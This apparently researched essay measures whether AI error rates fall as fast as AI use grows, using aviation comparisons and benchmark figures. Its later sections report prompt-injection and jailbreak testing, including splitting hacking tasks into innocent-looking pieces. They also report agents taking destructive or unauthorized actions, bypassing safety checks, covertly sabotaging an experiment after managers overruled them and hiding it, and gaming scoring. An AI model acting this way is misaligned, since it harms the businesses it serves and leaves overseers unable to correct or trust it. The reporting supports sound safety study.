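AI use has grown much faster than air travel or nuclear power. The fatality risk in US aviation fell 83% in ten years, or 16% a year. Even if better safety practices caused the entire fall, that yearly rate is only half the 33% cut in failure rate needed each year to offset the recent growth in ChatGPT's weekly users. Offsetting the growth in ChatGPT's daily messages between June 2024 and June 2025 would have required an 83% cut in one year.

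AI developers may still be able to keep up with growth. Airlines need years to refit their fleets and retrain their pilots, while a developer can update a model for every user within days. But frequent updates also create more chances to introduce a fault that affects every user, and leave less time to learn from each version. Oster, Strong and Zorn criticized the US aviation programme for concentrating on past accidents when growth would bring new dangers. This focus would be a bigger problem for AI, because a developer may replace a model within months.

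Aviation also didn't have to make up for accidents becoming more deadly. Boeing's totals give about 48 onboard deaths per fatal accident from 1959 to 2015, and 36 from 2016 to 2025. Including the Air India crash, which killed 241 people on board, would raise the later figure to about 42. The MIT calculation likewise assumed that the harm from a damaged reactor core would stay the same. A crash can kill only the people on board and those it hits, but an AI agent's ability to break into networks has no such natural limit and has already risen sharply.

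Airlines could tell whether they were improving because crashes are hard to miss and officials investigate them. Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot may never learn that it was bad. But developers can look for warning signs by logging every session, as a flight recorder logs every flight, and counting risky actions that happened to do no harm.

The aviation figures are least useful for judging deliberate attacks. Boeing's accident statistics exclude sabotage, hijacking and terrorism, and AVweb's *Airlines Show Dramatic Safety Improvement* notes that the 65% figure excludes the 2001 terrorist attacks. Barnett (2006), in *World Airline Safety*, estimates that crime and terrorism caused the equivalent of 1.4 full crashes a year worldwide in 2000–2004, compared with about 4.5 from accidents. Attacks therefore accounted for almost a quarter of the total. Better pilot training does little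 to stop a bomber. Unlike the mountains that terrain warnings detect, people who write jailbreaks and prompt injections adapt to new defenses, so aviation's success is better evidence about reducing ordinary AI errors than about stopping attacks.

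## Have errors in ordinary use fallen as fast as use has grown?

Ordinary errors have become rarer in most of the products and tests with comparable figures. In chatbots and search summaries, error rates have sometimes fallen enough to offset recent growth in users, but not enough to offset the surge in ChatGPT messages between 2024 and 2025. Newer agents also fail less often than older ones on jobs of the same length, but agent use seems to have grown faster than failure rates have fallen. People can also give a better agent longer jobs, on which it may fail as often as the old one did on short jobs.

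### Factual errors in chatbot answers

OpenAI tests its models on queries like those ChatGPT users send, lets them search the web, and uses another model to look for false claims. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that 11.6% of the standard version's answers contained a major factual error, down from 20.6% for GPT-4o, released 15 months earlier. The rate was 4.8% for the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering, compared with 22.0% for the earlier reasoning model o3.

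The fall from 20.6% to 11.6% is a cut of 44%, or about 37% a year, slightly more than the 33% a year needed to offset the latest growth in ChatGPT's weekly users. But daily messages had grown 5.8-fold in the year before GPT-5 arrived, so the number of answers containing a major error would still have more than tripled. Even if everybody had switched from GPT-4o to the reasoning version of GPT-5, that number would have grown by about a third.

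OpenAI has since reported further progress. In December 2025 it said that GPT-5.2's answers contained errors 30% less often than those of GPT-5.1, released a month earlier. In March 2026 it said that GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but that its full answers were only 18% less likely to contain an error. Longer answers could explain the difference. If errors are rare, 22% more claims per answer would be enough. The December and March reductions can't be multiplied together, because OpenAI used different sets of queries. In March it used queries where users had flagged a factual error, which were probably harder than ordinary ones.

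Google's models have improved too. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3's in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. That rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of admitting that it doesn't know, on the questions it doesn't get right. A model can therefore lower its rate by declining to answer more often. Users benefit from that, but the share of all answers that are wrong fell by less than 38 points.

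### Google's AI Overviews

The best-documented case outside the developers' own reports is AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. At the request of the New York Times, the startup Oumi tested them with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions compiled by OpenAI. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* reports that 85% of the summaries were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. The test covered 4,326 searches.

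The error rate therefore fell from 15% to 9%, a 40% cut. If people saw more than 1.67 times as many summaries as before, the total number of errors would still rise.

Whether use grew that fast depends on the measure. Google reported over 2 billion monthly users of AI Overviews in its *Q2 earnings call* of July 2025 and over 2.5 billion at *I/O 2026* the following May. But the same people may also see summaries more often, so several companies track the share of searches that produce one. *Google's AI Overviews now appear in 43% of searches* (Drecksler, 2026) gives Similarweb's figures. SQ Magazine gives BrightEdge's figures and Semrush's earlier ones, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) gives Semrush's latest.

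| Measure | Period | Change | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly users | July 2025 to May 2026 | 2 billion to 2.5 billion | 1.25 times |
| Share of searches (Similarweb) | Year to July 2026 | 15% to 43% | 2.9 times |
| Share of searches (BrightEdge) | February 2025 to February 2026 | 31% to 48% | 1.5 times |
| Share of searches (Semrush) | July to November 2025 | 24.6% to 15.7% | 0.64 times |
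| Share of searches (Semrush) | November 2025 to July 2026 | 15.7% to 48% | 3.1 times |

The trackers follow different sets of searches, which may be why they disagree so much. The total number of searches is also growing. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), credits the AI features with part of that growth but doesn't say how much.

Only four months passed between Oumi's two tests. At Similarweb's yearly pace, the share of searches with a summary would have grown about 1.4 times, so total errors would have fallen by about 15%. At BrightEdge's pace they would have fallen by about 30%, and at Semrush's more recent pace they would have risen slightly. Over a full year at Similarweb's pace, total errors would rise by about 70% despite a single 40% cut in the error rate, unless accuracy improved again.

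The accuracy figures are also less reliable than they look. According to Webb (2026, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*), the breakdown for Gemini 3 covers only the 1,609 questions whose summaries had citations Oumi could trace to a specific passage. Oumi could compare the two models directly on just 158 questions. On those, errors fell from 11% to 6%, or from about 17 wrong answers to 9 or 10. The proportional fall is similar to the headline one, but with so few errors, a good part of it could be chance.

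A Google spokesperson, quoted in The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), said the study had "serious holes." The spokesperson objected that it used one AI to grade another, and that its benchmark was old and full of errors, with questions that don't reflect what people search for.

The complaint about errors in the benchmark may help Google. A wrong answer in the key makes a correct summary look wrong in both rounds. If such mistakes accounted for 3 percentage points each time, the true error rate would have fallen from 12% to 6%, a cut of 50% rather than 40%. On the graders, Webb replies that researchers routinely use one model to judge another and that Oumi staff checked a sample by hand, but one of the samples contained only 25 summaries.

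Google's point about unrepresentative questions is stronger. The Decoder explains that SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model got wrong during screening, so its error rate is probably higher than the rate for ordinary searches. This difference matters most for estimates of the total number of wrong answers. The New York Times' *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?* says that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, based on more than five trillion searches a year. A 9% error rate on all those searches would mean about 51 million wrong answers an hour. If 43% of searches produce a summary, the figure drops to about 22 million, and it drops further if ordinary searches are easier than SimpleQA's questions.

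But Oumi also found that, on the 158 shared questions, the proportion of summaries that were correct and fully supported by their cited sources fell from 52% to 38%. If unsupported answers count as failures, the failure rate rose from 48% to 62%. (News reports say that unsupported answers rose from 37% to 56% of the correct ones. In Webb's breakdown, these are percentages of all answers, and the rise among correct answers was from about 42% to 60%.) Google may draw on text that it doesn't cite, so an unsupported claim isn't necessarily invented. But a reader who follows the link has less chance of catching a mistake, which could make the remaining errors more harmful.

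### Replies to people in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. At the same share, it would be 1.8 million of the 1.2 billion users in September 2026. These figures measure need, not a failure rate, since most of these people may receive good replies. In the formula for expected harm, they belong in N, the volume of use.

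The failure rate is the share of replies that fall short of what OpenAI wants. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 that month had cut this rate by 65% in real conversations about suicide and self-harm. It also tested the model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations on the same subject, where 9% of the updated model's replies fell short, down from 23% for the previous version.

A 65% cut in the rate of bad replies offsets a 2.9-fold increase in use. ChatGPT's weekly users grew only about 1.5-fold in the following year, so the number of bad replies would have fallen by almost half if the improvement lasted and distressed people remained the same share of users. This is the clearest case here of a failure rate falling faster than use grew.

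OpenAI wrote the standard and did the grading, though, and the standard leaves room for judgment. Clinicians who rated replies independently agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also chose the test conversations because they were hard, and one person may receive many replies, so multiplying 1.2 million people by 9% does not show that ChatGPT fails 108,000 of them a week.

### Are agents becoming more reliable?

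Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They tested the models on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent plays an airline's customer service representative and can issue refunds or change bookings. About half of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks are faulty, so the researchers used only the 26 that earlier work had verified.

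Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made the agent's tools fail 20% of the time. Afterward they asked the agent how confident it was in its work. From the results they calculated twelve measures, grouped into four dimensions:

- *Consistency* is whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, each time it attempts a task.
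- *Robustness* is how much of its accuracy it keeps when the wording, the data format or the tools change.
- *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- *Safety* combines how often it breaks a rule with how much harm the violation would do.

The overall score, which averages the first three, rose only slightly over the two years. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and larger models were frequently less consistent than smaller ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but some did worse when the same request was worded differently.

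Agents did fail less often over the same period, as accuracy rose substantially, but Rabanser and colleagues designed their score to be independent of accuracy. They calculate the consistency of results on each task as (2r − 1)², where r is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that fails all five attempts scores a perfect 1, as does one that succeeds every time, while one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. The score therefore measures how erratic an agent is, which affects the severity of failures more than their frequency. Users can learn to check the tasks that an agent always fails, or do those tasks themselves, but if it fails at random they have to check everything.

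Calibration, the match between average confidence and average success, improved noticeably in recent models. But a well-calibrated agent can still be unable to tell its successes from its failures. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reviewer find the failures. The ability to tell successes from failures generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at it.

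Rule violations come closest to measuring harmful failures, and they fell markedly. On τ-bench, the rules covered unauthorized changes, wrong amounts of money, identity checks and attempts to get around company policy. The newest models broke them least often. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violations, and most violations were of low or moderate severity.

Still, 26 tasks attempted five times each give only 130 runs per model. Even a model with no violations in 130 independent runs could have a true violation rate of about 2%, and repeated attempts at the same task are not fully independent. At that rate, an airline's agent handling 100,000 such requests a day would commit about 2,000 violations a day.

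Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They used only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and had an AI model judge the violations. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero where possible. Agents in real use often run at higher temperatures, so they may be less consistent than those in the study. The overall score also leaves out safety, which showed some of the clearest progress, so it understates the improvement for anyone mainly concerned with rule violations.

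### Longer tasks and the constant-hazard model

An agent's failure rate depends heavily on the length of the job. The research nonprofit METR measures this with the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes with a given probability. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a skilled person takes on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each agent six times per task, fits a curve to the results, and reads off the task lengths at which the agent succeeds 50% and 80% of the time.

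The simplest way to turn a horizon into a failure rate is Toby Ord's constant-hazard model, from 2025. Ord, a philosopher, supposes that an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, measured in human time. Success then halves with each additional horizon's worth of work, as the remaining amount of a radioactive substance does with each half-life. For a task of length t and a 50% horizon of h,

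failure rate = 1 − 0.5^(t/h)

| Task length | Failure rate with a one-hour horizon | Failure rate with a two-hour horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 minutes | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| 12 minutes | 12.9% | 6.7% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 29% |
| 2 hours | 75% | 50% |

Doubling an agent's horizon roughly halves its failure rate on short tasks. But if people respond by giving it tasks twice as long, the failure rate stays the same. Each failure may then do more harm, because it spoils twice as much work.

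METR's measurements show that the constant-hazard model is too optimistic about short tasks. If hazard were constant, the 80% horizon would be 32% of the 50% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the horizons of recent models from METR's data file, and the last column below adds the constant-hazard prediction.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon if hazard were constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
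| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 95 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 114 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 232 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 124 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 110 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 186 minutes | 336 minutes |

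The constant-hazard model predicts that Opus 4.6 will fail on 0.6% of six-minute tasks. The type of curve METR uses, drawn through Opus 4.6's two horizons, gives about 5.5%. Gus Hamilton later analyzed METR's data and found that the hazard declines with task length for every model, and Ord accepted the result.

The decline may come from mixing easy and hard tasks rather than from agents becoming more reliable as they work. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is a little over two hours. It always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that cannot do a certain kind of task will fail at it even when the task is short.

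A fairer comparison holds task length fixed. On METR's type of curve, the failure rate for a one-hour task falls from about 23% for Opus 4.5 to about 9% for Mythos Preview, released five months later. That drop would keep the number of failures level if use grew 2.5 times. But a user who gave 49-minute tasks to Opus 4.5 and now gives three-hour tasks to Mythos Preview will see one in five fail with both models.

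These figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5 to 61 hours, and METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier ones. Metavert reports that in at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged that the agent had exploited a flaw in the scoring. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and it endorsed neither number. METR's page, last updated in May, has no horizons for the Astra models.

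### Nines gained and nines needed

The table shows the reductions described above in nines, next to the gains needed to offset growth. The periods do not match exactly.

| Failure | Nines gained | Nines needed to offset growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers in AI Overviews | 0.22 in four months | 0.04 to 0.24 in four months, depending on the measure of use |
| ChatGPT answers with a major factual error, GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 0.25 in 15 months | 0.76 in 12 months (messages) |
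| ChatGPT's bad replies about suicide and self-harm | 0.46 from one update | 0.18 in the following year (weekly users) |
| Agents' failures on one-hour software tasks | 0.39 in five months | 0.7 in about seven months, if use grew fivefold |

The last figure is the least certain, because OpenAI's counts of people using its agents cover different products at different dates.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "every single nine is the same amount of work." He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in five years, or 0.4 to 0.6 a year. At that rate, a developer could easily offset last year's growth in ChatGPT's weekly users, but not the earlier growth in its messages.

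METR's trend implies somewhat faster progress. Metavert puts the current doubling time of the 50% horizon at 129 days, so horizons grow about sevenfold a year. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the growth at tenfold, which is within the margin of error. Under the constant-hazard model, a tenfold longer horizon adds one nine on short tasks of fixed length, which takes about 14 months with a 129-day doubling time. The time per nine is constant, which would fit Karpathy's rule if effort were constant too. But developers have been spending more each year, so the work per nine may be rising.

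The trend is also much less certain at the levels of reliability that matter most. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result, but it expects these horizons to follow a similar trend. Extrapolating from Mythos Preview's 50% horizon gives a 99% horizon of about 15 minutes if the chance of failure per minute is constant, and about three minutes with the type of curve METR uses. A 99% success rate on three-minute tasks would be far too low for an agent working without supervision.

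Aviation is a counterexample to Karpathy's rule. By the estimates that American airlines and regulators used, the last part of their planned safety improvement would have cost about 40 times as much per nine as the first. If AI errors follow that pattern, each further cut in errors will cost developers more. However, they will need smaller cuts each year if growth in use slows, as it has among ChatGPT's users. Growth in the use of agents has not shown a similar slowdown.

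## Have models become harder to attack and less prone to harmful actions?

Anthropic's newer models resist familiar attacks better than its older ones, and on one test they take destructive actions far less often. But Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, did worse on several tests than Claude Mythos Preview had done two months earlier. A stronger automated attacker also hijacked coding agents that had looked fairly secure. Anthropic ran or commissioned most of these tests on its own models, so they provide little evidence about the rest of the industry.

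### Prompt injection, once and many times

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, measures how often hidden instructions can hijack an agent. Its Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark has 19 scenarios and uses attacks that human experts wrote and that worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives the results for three models. (Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has extra filters against misuse in hacking and biology.)

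Anthropic's models had scored close to the best possible on ART for several releases, so the company moved to a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the results. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once.

| Benchmark | Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
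| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ART | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.1% | – | 9.6% |
| ART | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 0.1% | – | 6.1% |
| ART | Claude Mythos 5 (June) | 0.1% | – | 4.8% |
| Newer benchmark | Claude Fable 5 (June) | 0.6% | 6.5% | – |
| Newer benchmark | Claude Opus 5 (July) | 0.4% | 4.8% | – |
| Newer benchmark | Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | 0.1% | 1.0% | – |

The first three models all have an attack success rate of 0.1% for single attempts on ART, but rounding hides the differences between them, since 0.1% can mean anything from 0.05% to 0.15%. Over 100 attempts, Mythos 5 let through half as many attacks as Opus 4.8, but only a fifth fewer than Mythos Preview, a gain of 0.1 nines. Progress was much faster on the newer benchmark, where the attack success rate over 15 attempts fell by 85%, or 0.8 nines, in the three months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

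On both benchmarks, attackers are more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. Fable 5.1 has three nines of reliability against one attempt and two nines against 15. Attacks on Fable 5 have a 0.6% chance of succeeding in one attempt and a 6.5% chance over 15, which is not far below the 8.6% expected if the attempts were fully independent.

One attack can also harm many people at once, as a shared fault can. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and hijack every agent that follows the instructions in it.

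Other developers' models did much worse on the newer benchmark. Attacks on the best of them, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time, and attacks on most of the others succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time. The comparison isn't quite even, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models with Anthropic's misuse filters on and the others as their developers offer them to the public. Still, the gap between Fable 5.1 and the weakest of the other developers' models is 1.7 nines, about twice the improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. For now, a company's choice of model may affect its risk more than a few months of progress does.

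### Attackers that adapt

A fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because real attackers change their methods when they fail. For this reason, Gray Swan also has an automated attacker, Shade, which learns from its attempts on earlier models. In the coding test, Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios.

In June, Shade succeeded in 7.03% of its attempts on Opus 4.8, none of its attempts on Mythos Preview, and 0.45% of its attempts on Mythos 5. If every attempt on Mythos 5 had been equally likely to succeed, independently of the others, Shade would have broken about 24 of the 40 scenarios. It broke eight, so the weakness was concentrated in a few scenarios.

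In September, the same attack succeeded against Fable 5 in 9.70% of attempts, more than 20 times the June rate for the same underlying model. The main reason is that the September test included Anthropic's filter against hacking, which passes suspicious requests to the older Opus 4.8. It did so for 99% of the requests in this test. The filter, meant to prevent misuse by hackers, therefore made this attack more likely to succeed. Separate detectors for injected instructions reduced the rate to 2.42%.

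Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with detectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |

Opus 5 lost 1.5 nines without any change to the model. It also fell from second best of the four to worst, so the model that does better against a weak attacker may not be safer against a strong one. Anthropic regards the new test as far harsher than real conditions, because the attacker practices on the same 40 scenarios and can fail repeatedly without anyone noticing. That's a fair objection to the absolute rates, but attackers will also have better models each year, and progress measured against last year's attacks doesn't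 account for that.

All of Shade's successes against Fable 5.1 in the harder test came from requests that the filter had rerouted to Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. This suggests that the new model is much more robust than the 56.9% figure implies, although the requests that the filter left for Fable 5.1 may have contained milder attacks.

Adding safeguards has often made more difference than moving to a new model. In Anthropic's September test of agents that browse the web, attacks succeeded 6.04% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.64% against Fable 5.1, a gain of 0.36 nines. Adding Anthropic's strongest safeguards to Fable 5 cut its rate to 0.09%, a gain of 1.8 nines. With the same safeguards, none of 1,100 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

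Anthropic has needed those safeguards because some newer models resist attacks less well than earlier ones. It found Opus 4.8 somewhat less resistant to prompt injection than Opus 4.7 and closed the gap with added protection. In the June browser test, attacks on the unprotected Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time, compared with 5.9% for Mythos Preview. Updated safeguards reduced both rates to zero.

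### Jailbreaks

Shortly before Fable 5's release, AISI, the UK government's testing body, tested the filters meant to stop the model from helping with hacking. Anthropic published AISI's interim findings. Within a few hours, the testers had a jailbreak that got answers to individual questions about attacking computers. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. They could not reliably get it to complete a long attack before the launch, though they were still trying.

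Fable 5 withstood part of the test for a few days. AISI cautions that the time its testers took does not measure how robust Fable 5 is relative to other models, because they had little time and had to adapt their methods to long agent tasks. So the result can't show whether jailbreaks take more expert effort than they used to.

Anthropic expects its filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to hold out indefinitely. It plans to update them quickly if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks most or all hacking tasks.

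In a public competition, people had made about 100,000 attempts by June to get past similar filters on Opus 4.8, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. They found no universal jailbreak and two that each worked on a single task, or one success per 50,000 attempts or 500 hours. But contestants couldn't automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after the filter blocked it. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, got the protected Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser by using its own software and repeated attempts. Adapting an earlier jailbreak to the final filters took five days. Two other firms completed none of the tasks they tried.

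The best comparison between models comes from an automated attacker that Anthropic built from Opus 4.7. It could split a hacking task into innocent-looking pieces and retry when a filter stopped it. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 5% for Fable 5. That is a gain of 0.1 nines from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, and of 1.1 nines from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. However, Anthropic developed this attacker while improving the filters, so they may do better against it than against a new one.

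That improvement came from the filters rather than the model itself. Anthropic also gave unfiltered models 61 malicious requests for help with things like malware, ten times each. Mythos Preview complied with 4.6% of them, and the newer Mythos 5 with 9.8%. Over the same period, the share of legitimate security requests that the model failed to help with fell from 8.9% to 0.4%. In the September version of the test, Opus 5 complied with 16.4% of malicious requests and Mythos 5.1 with 9.7%.

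### Destructive actions

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings about Mythos Preview, reports the steepest improvement in any of these tests. The failure rate on an evaluation of destructive actions in production systems (the live systems a business depends on) fell from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. That is a gain of 1.5 nines in about five months, and two-thirds of it came between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

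The improvement did not continue with Mythos 5. In June, Anthropic reported results from a different test, which starts from real coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or altering a live database. Anthropic cut each session off just before the harmful step, let another model continue for up to eight actions in a simulated environment, and had Opus 4.7 judge the result. Mythos 5 took destructive actions about as often as Mythos Preview, and both did so more often than Opus 4.8.

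Mythos 5's destructive actions also tended to have a larger impact than the other two models', for example by changing a shared database rather than one person's code. Mythos 5 bypassed safety checks more often as well. An operator who tracked only the failure rate would have seen little change from Mythos Preview and missed the rise in severity.

Even in this test, which Anthropic built to provoke such actions, they occurred in only 1% to 2% of sessions. Since April, the newest model has not always rated best on Anthropic's broader measures of alignment. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview and about level with Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1 improved on Mythos 5 but was slightly worse than Opus 5, which came out between them.

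### Rerunning the Mythos 5 break-in

During a hacking exercise, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic then built a simulation of the exercise in which the model can succeed only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, a gain of 0.43 nines.

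The exercise tells a model to attack something and then leaves it no legitimate way to finish, so these figures don't estimate how often the models misbehave in ordinary work. In every case where the two newer models did harm, they had first written, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore unsure how worrying the 30% is.

There is better evidence that Mythos 5 would have behaved badly even with clearer signs that the internet was real. Researchers restarted the original run from various points after editing what the model could see. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but its behavior did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model were much more likely to recognize a real system when they saw single pieces of the same evidence without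 the preceding run.

By contrast, Opus 4.7, which had assumed that a real company was part of its exercise, went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized it. None of the original prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack, so clearer instructions might have prevented some of the harm from Opus 4.7, though probably not from Mythos 5.

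### Tests across several developers

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested models from six developers in the same invented situations. In one, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment, and its managers have overruled it. The researchers ran each model 20 times and counted how often the agent interfered without permission, for example by blocking the experiment or secretly replacing a file so that it would have no effect.

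| Developer | Earlier to later models | Runs with unauthorized interference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 8, 13, 2, 5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | 5, 7 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19, 8 |

None of these is a steady trend. The OpenAI difference could easily be due to chance, since 5 in 20 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 11% to 47%. The Google models differ in type, so the fall from 19 to 8 may not reflect progress over time. The drop from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is too large to be due to chance, but Lynch and colleagues had refined the situation partly by trying it on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that a low rate may only mean they didn't find the version of the situation that would have led that model to act harmfully.

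The models differed more sharply in whether they hid their interference. Most models that interfered told the team what they had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro hid it in 11 of its 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, hid it once. The other ten models never hid it. Hidden interference is probably more severe, because the company would go on to use a model that it wrongly believed it had altered.

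### How the gains compare with growth

Use of agents may have grown about fivefold in seven months, going by OpenAI's incomplete figures. To offset that growth, reliability must improve by 0.1 nines a month. The table applies this rate to the time between each pair of releases.

| Failure | Models | Change in failure rate | Nines gained | Nines needed for growth in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
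| Prompt injection, 100 attempts (ART) | Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 | 6.1% to 4.8% | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Prompt injection, 15 attempts (newer benchmark) | Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 6.5% to 1.0% | 0.81 | 0.3 |
| Prompt injection in browsers, no added safeguards | Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 6.0% to 2.6% | 0.36 | 0.3 |
| Help with malicious coding requests, no filters | Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 | 4.6% to 9.8% | −0.33 | 0.2 |
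| Destructive actions in production systems | Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 25% to 0.8% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Severe harm in the simulated break-in | Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 | 80% to 30% | 0.43 | 0.3 |

Any remaining improvement can offset rising severity. For destructive actions, a full nine remains, so expected harm would have stayed level even if each such action had become ten times as damaging. The remaining improvement would offset a threefold rise in severity for prompt injection on the newer benchmark, but a rise of only about a third in the simulated break-in.

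Between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, failure rates fell by less than use grew, even before counting any increase in severity. Hacking failures probably didn't become much more severe, since AISI found the two models about equally capable at hacking, with each taking over AISI's small test network in six attempts out of ten. Other failures may have become more severe, as the results on destructive actions suggest.

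These comparisons are rough, because they set Anthropic's failure rates against OpenAI's growth. The answer can also reverse with a different pair of models. Replacing Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5 would halve an attacker's chance of success on ART but make destructive actions more likely. For jailbreaks, the relevant growth is in attempts rather than users. The 1.1-nine difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 would offset an 11-fold increase in attempts, if the filters did as well against real attackers as against Anthropic's own.

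### Why rates in tests may not match rates in use

Developers keep changing their tests, partly because the old ones become too easy for newer models. In the June browser test, 29.7% of attacks succeeded against the unprotected Mythos 5. In September's version, 6.0% succeeded against Fable 5, which is the same underlying model. Changing the test made about twice as much difference as moving from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Gray Swan also discovered that some runs it had labeled "without thinking" had let the models reason before acting, which can make them harder to hijack.

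Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Anthropic's researchers look for signs of this awareness in a model's internal activity and count the test conversations in which it affected the model's choices. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. In the post, cheema criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

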